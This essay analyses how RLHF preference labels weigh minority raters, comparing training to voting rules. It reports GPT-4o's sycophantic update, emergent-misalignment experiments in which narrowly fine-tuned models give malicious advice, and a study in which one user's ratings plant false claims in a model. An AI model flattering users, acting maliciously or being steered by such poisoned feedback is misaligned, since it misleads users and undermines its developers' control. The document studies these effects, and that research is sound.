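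Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Most of the company's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

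When a developer combines several reward signals, a small change in their weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and strong optimisation can turn that narrow lead into a large change in behaviour.

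Users may have sincerely liked each supportive answer they received and still disliked a chatbot that flattered everyone. Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is especially biased towards agreement when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they share any misconception in the prompt. Thumbs ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts. A minority that wanted candour got the same flattering chatbot, and more ratings from the same user base might only have made it more flattering.

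The case shows that labels can have an effect that the people who gave them did not intend, but it does not show how much the labels contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that no single default could suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

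### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also have side effects on subjects unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. They also saw broad misbehaviour when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This reinforcement learning setup is closer to RLHF because the model receives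 only a score and no examples to copy.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, or *personas*, from the text it first trains on. Adopting a malicious or sarcastic persona makes the model more likely to give bad advice about cars, but the model also takes on the persona's other behaviour. They found an internal feature they associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

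Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked these features to web texts about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different account, in which harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep personas apart. Both accounts could be partly right, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly.

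The effect may also be less stable than it seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to small details of the data. Models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the answers differed in length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counters that matching the lengths removes an apparent immunity to being misaligned again but leaves the misalignment itself.

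These experiments show that a model may generalise from a narrow set of examples to an overall character. If a minority of raters rewarded sarcastic answers about films, for example, the model might also be sarcastic about illness. But the experiments trained models on dangerous advice, so they do not show that ordinary labels, such as raters' conflicting judgements about tone or politics, would make a chatbot malicious.

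### What a single user can change

OpenAI's update involved feedback from a great many people. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) examined how far one person could change a model for everyone using only prompts and ratings. The experiments used small open models and mixed one simulated user's ratings into a much larger set of ordinary feedback.

In one test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from a user promoting false claims about imaginary things. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about them, it picked the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the test, compared with 5% before training. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

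The number of ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement from 34% to 73%. By contrast, under the average rule, a voter with 1% of the weight can move the result by at most 0.01.

The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that it therefore did little to cancel the user's influence. On the question at issue, the user was practically the only voter, so the result does not mean that 1% of raters can override the other 99%. A small group's share of all labels is a poor guide to its influence, which may be great over a subject that nobody else rates, such as a local custom or an uncommon illness, and very small over one that everybody rates.

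The effect was also much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the imaginary things and the financial news, most open-ended tests showed no change. Even when the manipulative user gave 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of answers in a preliminary test contained the false content. Changes to how the model wrote code carried over better, reaching 60% of open-ended answers. The researchers suggest that feedback strengthens an existing ability more easily than it teaches a new fact. A minority that wants a style the model already knows may therefore gain influence more easily than one whose concerns barely appear in the model's original training data.

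### How behaviour changes with a group's share

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With health advice, mild misbehaviour on unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the examples were bad, but with computer code it took 75%. A 30% share could therefore change the model's general behaviour if the examples were health advice, yet have no visible effect if they were code.

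Bad examples can change a model before they visibly affect its behaviour. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misbehaviour score was still zero. A group whose labels seem to have no effect may therefore be close to a threshold, and a few more labels could produce a sudden change.

The order of training also matters. After training on the full 6,000 insecure programs made GPT-4o misbehave, training on about 120 secure ones reduced its misbehaviour score to 0.1%. In a simple average, those 120 examples would have about 2% of the weight. A group whose examples enter training late may therefore have far more influence than its size would give it in a budget ballot, where votes count equally whether officials open them first or last.

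A larger share of the training examples can sometimes have less influence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data in which some examples carried a hidden trait, such as a tendency to answer in German. They kept the total at 30,000 examples and measured how often the trait appeared in a particular context. It appeared in none of the answers when no examples carried it, in 58.7% when 30% of the examples did, and in none when all of them did.

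The proposed explanation is that the other examples provide a contrast. If every example carries the trait, the model has trouble linking it to a particular feature of the examples. Similar examples without the trait help it make that link. The peak moved between repeated experiments, and one model learned the trait without any contrast when it had enough examples. Still, the result means a group's influence can depend on what everyone else contributes, even if nobody else addresses the same question.

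This could occasionally help a minority. If its members write in a recognisable dialect, the contrast with other people's data might teach the model to use their preferred style only with them. But these experiments used example answers rather than raters' preferences, and the same mechanism could just as easily teach the model to show an unwanted trait in response to that dialect.

Earlier studies disagree on whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the training data matters more. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, however much other data there was. In another, which used preference data for RLHF, a broad hidden behaviour did not appear when less than about 5% of the labels were harmful.

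### Does the voting argument need a straight line?

An uneven response does not by itself defeat the minority-protection argument. Suppose the average of people's votes is $v$ and the resulting behaviour is $h(v)$, where $h$ is a curve that always rises. A person who wants behaviour $b$ then wants the average vote to be $h^{-1}(b)$, the value at which the curve reaches $b$. This moves everyone's ideal point but leaves the game otherwise unchanged, so there is still one equilibrium outcome and most people still vote at the extremes.

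How much the minority gets depends on the curve. In each row below, a 30% minority wants 0.9, the majority wants 0.1, and everyone votes strategically.

| How behaviour responds to the average vote | Formula for $h(v)$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $v$ | 0.30 |
| Strongly at first, then less | $\sqrt{v}$ | 0.55 |
| Hardly at first, then sharply | $\dfrac{v^3}{v^3 + (1-v)^3}$ | 0.10 |

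With the square-root curve, the minority gets far more than its share. With the last curve, the minority's votes alone would bring the outcome to only 0.07, so the majority can still get exactly the 0.10 it wants. The majority could do the same against a 5% minority under a plain average.

People also need to know the curve to vote well. Suppose the minority wants 0.4 instead of 0.9. If behaviour responds in proportion, its members should all vote 1, which brings the outcome to 0.30. With the square-root curve, voting 1 overshoots to 0.55, and an average vote of about 0.53 would give them exactly 0.4. A group that doesn't know the curve therefore can't tell whether an extreme vote will help it or overshoot.

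If the curve rises and then falls, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the argument fails because another vote for a trait past the peak reduces that trait. When labels also affect traits that nobody voted on, a single curve cannot describe the result, and even a group that gets the warmth it asked for may be worse off.

### How predictable are the effects?

Researchers designed most of these experiments to find surprising generalisation, so it probably happens less often than the results suggest. Ordinary fine-tuning often does what developers intend. The warmth training did make the models warmer, and the cold versions kept their accuracy. Developers would be unlikely to use preference labels if training on them usually produced unrelated behaviour.

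Some side effects are also predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. Small effects do not necessarily grow when training is repeated. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated rounds of one kind of fine-tuning rarely amplified a trait. In the examples it shows, the trait grew only with 30 samples, and with more samples it held steady or faded. The paper adds that repeated training on users' preferences could still plausibly amplify a trait each time.

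More varied data should help when training credits the wrong trait. Tie training, the remedy that Thornley and colleagues propose, adds pairs of equally good answers. In the warmth example, raters might see two equally warm answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and call them a tie. This would train the reward model to give no credit for agreement, and the trained model would then agree with mistaken users 64% of the time instead of 69%. The rise from 50% to 64% would remain, because it comes from the answers the starting model tends to write.

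Raters could also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used short reasons, such as "avoids collisions", to train reward models for agents that carry out tasks. In conditions that differed from training, these reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods. A rater who could say "I chose this for its warmth, not because it agrees" would have more control over how the label affects the model.

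Adding data is a less certain remedy. More labels reduce random error, but they do not separate two traits that always occur together, and in the work by Clarke and colleagues extra data made an unwanted effect stronger. The benefit depends on whether the new data shows the traits separately and includes people who disagree about them.

Predictability also helps developers much more than raters. A developer could train models on several different mixtures of labels, measure the response curve, and adjust the training so that a 30% group gets close to 30% of the influence. This would be expensive, and the developer might have to repeat it for each subject, because results differed so much between health advice and computer code. Most raters could not run such tests.

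## What changes when feedback is a series of yes-or-no choices?

A voter on the school budget can name any number from 0 to 1, but a rater usually gives a thumbs up or down, or picks one of two answers. A rater can't exaggerate with a single label like this, because they can only state their preference or reverse it.

This restriction alone does little damage to the minority-protection argument, because nearly everyone in a large average vote names 0 or 1 anyway.

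Which two options people are given matters more. On a binary budget ballot, voters choose between the two ends of the scale. A rater compares two answers that the model happened to generate, which may be close together.

Suppose a chatbot's bluntness is at level $y$. In each round, raters compare a slightly blunter answer with a slightly gentler one, and the developer moves the model towards the answer that more people chose. Everyone whose ideal point is above $y$ picks the blunter answer. If $F(y)$ is again the share of people whose ideal points are at or below $y$, the model stops where

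$$1 - F(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Yes-or-no comparisons take the model to the median ideal point, the outcome of majority voting. Average voting with a cap of 1 instead stops at the point $y$ where $1 - F(y) = y$, where $F(y)$ is the share of raters whose ideal point is at or below $y$. If a minority wants 0.9 and the majority wants 0.1, the comparisons take the model to 0.1, whether the minority makes up 10% of raters or 49%.

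The penalty for moving away from the starting model can restore some protection. Suppose it pulls the model towards a starting level $y_0$ with strength $\lambda$. The model then stops where the lead of the "blunter" labels balances the pull:

$$1 - 2F(y) = \lambda\,(y - y_0)$$

With $y_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, this becomes $1 - F(y) = y$, which is the condition for average voting. The outcome with a 30% minority is then 0.30. With $\lambda = 1$, or with a starting level of 0.1, the model ends up at 0.1. In this simplified picture, how well the minority is protected depends on where the developer anchors the model and how firmly.

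### What one label leaves out

A label records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) illustrates the problem this causes with an example about a compromise. The paper uses different prompts in place of voters, but the example works equally well with three raters. The table gives one set of values that fits it.

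| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first rater | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value to second rater | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value to third rater | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total value** | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| **Borda score** | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Answer C has the highest total value, although it is nobody's favourite. The first two raters prefer A to C by only 0.1, but they would give the same labels if C were worthless to them. A therefore beats C by two labels to one and wins the Borda count. With A chosen, the third rater gets a value of 0 instead of the 0.5 they would get from C.

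Zhao and colleagues prove that no training method avoids this problem in general. They treat a model as having a fixed set of abilities, with preference training only teaching it which one to use for each prompt. Even with unlimited, error-free labels, every method has some goals for which the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities. A small amount of graded feedback, such as flags on especially poor answers, could remove most of this shortfall.

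Yes-or-no feedback can heavily disadvantage a minority with a lot at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information lowered value by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raised it by 10 units for each of the other 20%, average value would rise by 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels would favour leaving it out. The paper adds that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

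However, the minority-protection argument never depended on strength of preference. When the budget outcome is 0.30, a voter who desperately wants 0.9 and one who mildly prefers 0.4 both vote 1, and their votes count equally. Binary labels and strategic average voting both lose information about strength of preference that would help a developer maximise welfare.

### Why pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

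For a single pair of answers, training follows the majority. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) explain in *Differential Voting* that the best-fitting scores always put the more popular answer ahead, and that the gap between the scores grows without limit if the raters are unanimous.

The result is different when training combines labels on many pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda count, which they define as

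$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average win rate.

This happens because fitting the Bradley–Terry model adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more wins must end up with a higher score.

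The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so its result holds only approximately for real training.

The same paper shows that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' rankings. A rater can't place an answer higher than first, however much it matters to them. This limits each rater's influence, much as the ends of the scale do in average voting, but raters can still misreport their rankings.

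### How a majority can gain by misreporting

Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt, a balanced and a diplomatic answer to the question about the colleague. Sixty like the blunt answer best, then the balanced one, then the diplomatic one. The other 40 like the balanced answer best, then the diplomatic one, then the blunt one. Everyone labels all three pairs. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the other two.

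| What the raters do | Blunt | Balanced | Diplomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | **70%** | 20% |
| Half the majority picks diplomatic over balanced | **60%** | 55% | 35% |
| The minority responds by picking diplomatic over balanced | **60%** | 35% | 55% |

With honest labels, the balanced answer wins because everyone prefers it to the diplomatic answer, even though 60 raters prefer the blunt one. The Borda count here selects the minority's favourite, while a majority vote between the blunt and balanced answers would select the blunt one.

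The majority can take this away by pretending to like the balanced answer less. If half its members choose the diplomatic answer over the balanced one, the blunt answer wins. They hardly need to coordinate, since each could toss a coin when labelling that pair. The minority cannot effectively counter this, because it cannot raise either of the other answers above 55%.

The trick can backfire if too many people use it. If all 60 majority members and the minority chose the diplomatic answer over the balanced one, the diplomatic answer would win with 70%, and the majority would get the answer it likes least. Using the trick well therefore requires knowing something about the rule and other people's preferences.

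### How strength of preference returns

Raters cannot show how much they care with a single yes-or-no label, but over many labels they can express the strength of a preference, or exaggerate it, by answering more consistently, rating more often and choosing what to rate.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the model allows for inconsistent choices, especially between answers of similar value. If someone picks the warmer answer in 60 of 100 similar pairs, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41. If they pick it in 90, the gap is 2.2. A hundred binary labels therefore work like one graded ballot, and a rater can register the strongest possible preference by always choosing the same way. The labeler in the earlier example who pretended to care about emoji exaggerated in this way.

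Suppose a 30% minority prefers warm answers strongly enough to pick them 80% of the time, while the majority prefers brief answers but picks them only 60% of the time. Everyone gives the same number of labels.

| Who always chooses the same way | Labels favouring the warm answer |
|---|---|
| No one | 52% |
| Only the minority | 58% |
| Only the majority | 24% |
| Everyone | 30% |

If people's choices vary as in the choice model, the minority's stronger preference narrowly outweighs the majority's numbers. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the labels don't show how strongly they prefer it, and the 30% of raters who favor the warm answer supply 30% of the labels for each pair. With β at 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would then give the warm answer 30% of the time. In this special case, training on comparisons gives the same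 result as average voting.

A rater can be consistent without being strategic. Someone who slightly prefers warm answers and picks them every time is honest in the ordinary sense, but under the Bradley–Terry model their labels imply a very strong preference. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on raters' inconsistency to measure how strong their preferences are. Developers would need to know exactly how the two are related, and the paper shows that under another plausible relationship the trained model can still be far from the best one.

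Pooling makes the labels harder to interpret. If 60% of labels favour an answer, it may be that 60% of raters always choose it, or that every rater chooses it 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels alone are not enough to determine how preferences are distributed among different kinds of annotator. Determining this would take rankings of at least three answers. Reward models may also lose signs of disagreement that the labels do contain. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models reward decisive choices about as much when annotators disagreed as when they largely agreed.

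Rating more often raises a group's share of the labels, as in the earlier example of a 5% minority. If each member of a minority with population share $W$ gives $k$ times as many labels as each member of the majority, that share is

$$\frac{kW}{kW + 1 - W}$$

A 30% minority that rates twice as often as everyone else supplies 46% of the labels, and it reaches half when it rates about 2.3 times as often. A rater can be at most fully consistent, but can submit any number of ratings unless the developer sets a limit. The majority can respond by rating more too. If both groups double their original number of ratings, their shares return to 30% and 70%.

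People have limited time to rate responses, so the number of ratings they give may partly reflect how much they care. Someone who spends an evening correcting a chatbot's account of their religion probably cares a great deal about it. But the number also depends on how much free time people have, and a company can pay people or use software to submit ratings.

Users can also concentrate their ratings, for example by ignoring answers about recipes and rating every answer about religion. This matters most on subjects that few others rate, where Hillel and colleagues found that a small number of ratings could have a large effect. Users can also gain influence by leaving out labels. In the three-answer example, when everyone labels honestly, the balanced answer's fitted score is about 0.31 above the blunt answer's. If the majority skips the comparison between the balanced and diplomatic answers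 but labels the rest honestly, that lead shrinks to about 0.05.

### Saving votes for important decisions

Economists have designed a voting system that gives everyone the same total influence but lets them concentrate it on particular decisions. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) describes a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has one regular vote for every decision and a fixed stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like. The side with more votes wins. Bonus votes used on one decision are not available for later ones, so members have a reason to save them for the decisions they care about most.

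*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) examines how a series of yes-or-no votes affects a group that is always outnumbered. In its example, 55 people want three proposals to pass and 45 want all three to fail. Each member of the majority values passing the proposals at 3, 2 and 1, and each member of the minority values stopping them at 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary majority voting passes all three, even though stopping the third is worth more to the minority (45 × 3 = 135) than passing it is worth to the majority (55 × 1 = 55).

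With storable votes, the minority can save its votes for the third proposal. The majority has more votes and can still win any decision where it casts enough of them, so the minority tends to win when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. A minority win also raises total welfare most in those cases.

With enough bonus votes, there is an equilibrium in which a minority of at least two people sometimes wins, but there can also be equilibria in which it always loses. If everyone spreads their bonus votes evenly, the system works just like majority voting, and one minority member acting alone may be unable to change any result. The paper rules out such equilibria only when there are enough bonus votes and more decisions than members of the majority. For a chatbot with millions of users, meeting the second condition would take millions of separate decisions.

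Small minorities may gain nothing from bonus votes. Casella and colleagues analyze a case with two decisions and two bonus votes per person. In the equilibrium they study, the majority always wins when the minority is below 25% and the members of each group differ in which decision they care about most. The threshold rises to 40% if all members of a group share the same priorities.

They also tested this version with students, mostly in groups split three against two. The minority won 22–26% of decisions when group members shared the same priorities and around 15% when they did not. Under majority voting it would have won none. Compared with majority voting, the committees captured 2 percentage points more of the possible gain in total payoffs over random decisions when priorities were shared, but 10 points less when they were not.

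People did not need to work out the best strategy to benefit. In the 2006 experiments, few participants followed the equilibrium strategy closely, but nearly all spent more votes on decisions that were worth more to them. This was enough for total payoffs to match what the theory predicted. The gain over ordinary voting averaged 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, while groups of three did 3% worse.

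*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory, using survey responses to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it won at least one contest with a probability of 15–30%, and total welfare rose in 85–95% of those cases. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) studies a related system for electing several people at once, in which voters have as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. In both the paper's theory and its experiment, this system increases the minority's share of the seats and its turnout relative to the majority's.

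### Could raters use storable votes?

AI feedback meets one condition for storable votes, because people usually know how much they care about the answer in front of them. A developer could also impose a budget, for example by giving every user 100 rating points a month to divide among answers. Now, some users may rate hundreds of answers while others rate none. Paid annotators come closer to having a fixed budget, but they have to label the pairs they receive and cannot save a label for a more important pair.

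Other conditions are harder to meet. Committee members know how many decisions remain, and after each one they see the result and how many votes the others have left. A chatbot user rating answers doesn't know which questions will come up next month or what other raters have done. The theory also treats each decision as separate, whereas a label about religion may change how a model answers questions about history.

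The biggest difficulty may be the theory's assumption that how strongly people feel varies independently from one decision to the next. Storable votes could help a minority that wants accurate answers about one rare illness, because it could save its votes for that subject. They would help much less if the minority disliked the chatbot's tone in every conversation, since it would have no unimportant decisions on which to hold votes back.

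A minority that did gain from yes-or-no choices would get its way on a few subjects and have little influence on the rest. Under average voting, it would instead move the whole outcome part of the way towards its ideal point. Yes-or-no choices might be better for a religious community that mainly cares how a chatbot describes its beliefs.

### When labels change the next comparisons

In the simple storable-votes models, the result of one vote does not affect later proposals. Repeated preference training is different because the next pairs of answers often come from the model that earlier labels helped to train.

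If a model gives diplomatic answers with probability $p$ and blunt ones otherwise, the chance that two independently sampled answers include one of each is $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 42% when $p$ is 0.3. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, training cut diplomatic answers to about 2%, so raters who want more diplomacy could choose a diplomatic answer over a blunt one in only about 4% of new pairs.

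The majority's advantage can also grow with each round of training. Suppose 30% of labels favour the diplomatic answer, β is 1, and each round measures the penalty from the previous round's model. If the original model gives the diplomatic answer half the time, that share falls to 30% after one round, 16% after two and 7% after three, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the developer keeps measuring the penalty from the original model, the share stays at 30%. A minority's influence may therefore depend on which model the developer measures from, a choice that raters never see.

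Repeated choices also give raters a new motive. A rater who understood the process might choose an answer they like less so that the model keeps offering answers in that style. They would have no reason to do this in a single vote whose results are averaged.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a different motive, the desire for more weight in future rounds. In their model, labelers do not give binary labels. For each pair, they report a probability between 0 and 1 that the first answer is the better one. The system combines these reports as a weighted average, trains the model, and then learns from customers' experience which answer was actually better. It updates each labeler's weight by the rule

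$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{p}_{ij} - p_j)^2\right)$$

Here $w_i^t$ is labeler $i$'s weight in round $t$, $m$ is the number of pairs, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the labeler's report on pair $j$, and $p_j$ is 1 if the first answer turned out better and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce a labeler's weight.

Because errors are squared, labelers who want to keep their weight do best by reporting what they believe. A labeler who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1. By contrast, Hao and Duan prove that a plain average with equal weights never identifies the most accurate labeler, however many rounds there are.

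Other ways of adjusting weights can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a report within 0.2 of the truth earns a weight of 1, one within 0.5 earns 0.5, and anything further away earns nothing. The labeler who believes 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report and 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more. The paper also finds that labelers can gain weight by siding with the majority under a common method that estimates the truth from the reports themselves.

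The 2026 paper limits its method to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested. Questions of taste have no such answer, and using customers' experience instead could hurt a minority. Suppose 100 labelers report only their own taste over 100 rounds. Thirty always choose the diplomatic answer and 70 always choose the blunt one, while customers prefer the blunt answer 70% of the time. With the value of $\alpha$ that Hao and Duan recommend, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to about 15% after ten rounds and 7% after twenty. Labelers in the minority could keep their weight by predicting what most customers want, but their reports would then no longer express their own taste.

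## Do minority preferences survive training?

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users prefer diplomatic answers and 70% prefer blunt ones. The 30% can lose influence at four stages of training. The developer recruits raters and chooses what to show them, may merge several people's labels into one, fits a reward model to the labels, and then optimises the policy against that reward model. The last stage can reduce the minority's influence to almost nothing, even if the first three preserved its 30% share exactly.

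### Who rates, and what they see

Some minorities never reach the pool of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that OpenAI applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers when it hired contractors for InstructGPT. Suppose the researchers share the majority's tastes, and candidates from the majority agree with them on 85% of test comparisons. Candidates from the minority agree with the researchers at the same rate, except on the fifth of comparisons where the two groups have opposite preferences, where they agree only 15% of the time. Their overall agreement is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 71%, so the typical minority candidate misses the cut-off.

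Whether screening raters for agreement is a mistake depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and screening for agreement suits that purpose. It would defeat the purpose of having raters represent the public. Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in comparable work from 2022. The voting analogy holds only if raters have authority of their own, and they don't have it when a developer removes people for disagreeing with it.

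Some evidence suggests that the choice of raters affects the model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 US survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, which roughly fits the reported make-up of the InstructGPT contractors. Hardly any of those contractors were 65 or older, and the models represented that age group poorly. Models with no tuning on human feedback also represented it poorly, so recruitment cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI also did not publish who labelled the data for its commercial models.

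Raters who do get hired can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each, most of them edited to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The study then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of those answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

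This matters for training because developers usually use such models to write the answers that raters compare. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might want comfort that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater may pick the shortest, and the reward model is then trained on the rater's preference about length instead of their preference for religious comfort.

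Standard training methods failed to learn these preferences even from PRISM, which the paper describes as the most diverse open dataset before its own. A simple remedy was to ask a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the same training methods then learned much more. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge classified the answers, with an accuracy of 80–91% on examples that people had labelled, but its errors are too few to explain such a large increase.

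### Merging several labels into one

A developer who collects several labels on the same pair of answers may keep only the majority's choice. A split of 70 to 30 then looks the same as a unanimous vote. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to labels merged this way follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote. An answer that more than half of the raters like best always comes first.

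Merging labels can reverse the result of pooling them. In the earlier three-answer example, 60 of the 100 raters liked the blunt answer best, but pooling honest labels ranked the minority's favourite, the balanced answer, first. With merged labels, the blunt answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40 and ranks first, without any strategic voting by the majority.

Xiao and colleagues consider this an improvement because voting theorists generally want a rule to respect majorities. They also point out that in practice most comparisons get only one label, so there is nothing to merge. A 30% minority then decides about 30% of the comparisons. The table shows how that share falls as the developer merges more labels per comparison, assuming raters are a random sample and always side with their own group.

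| Labels merged per comparison | Comparisons that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% |
| 9 | 9.9% |
| 15 | 5.0% |

Developers usually pay for extra labels to reduce errors. If they combine those labels by majority vote, the extra labelling also removes most of the minority's preferences from the training data.

### Fitting one reward model

For a single pair of answers, fitting a reward model to unmerged labels loses no information, because the gap between the two scores still reflects how the labels split. Problems arise when groups want opposite things across many prompts and the reward model isn't given information about who gave each label.

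Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the choices of raters it had not seen, worse than chance. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. They then sorted the labels into three clusters and fitted a separate reward model to each. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

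The study was very small, with 60 simulated raters, 971 comparisons and 20 prompts, and it held back only a quarter of the raters for testing. The reward model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and the researchers did not train a policy. They assigned 20 raters to each of three groups, so there was no majority, although they describe the result as a majority dominating two minorities. The simulation does illustrate that one set of scores cannot rank short answers above long ones for some people and below them for others, unless something in the prompt reveals who is asking.

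### Optimising the policy

Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour answer $y$ over answer $y'$. The fitted gap between their scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy, where the scaling number $Z(x)$ cancels, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

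If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the first fraction is 1. The odds after training then equal the odds among the labels raised to the power 1/β.

For a 30% minority, the odds among the labels are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. With β at 1, training preserves these odds, and the model gives the minority's answer 30% of the time, as if it followed a randomly chosen rater each time. With β at 0.5, training squares the odds, and the share drops to about 15.5%. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, and the share drops to about 0.02%, or roughly one answer in 4,800.

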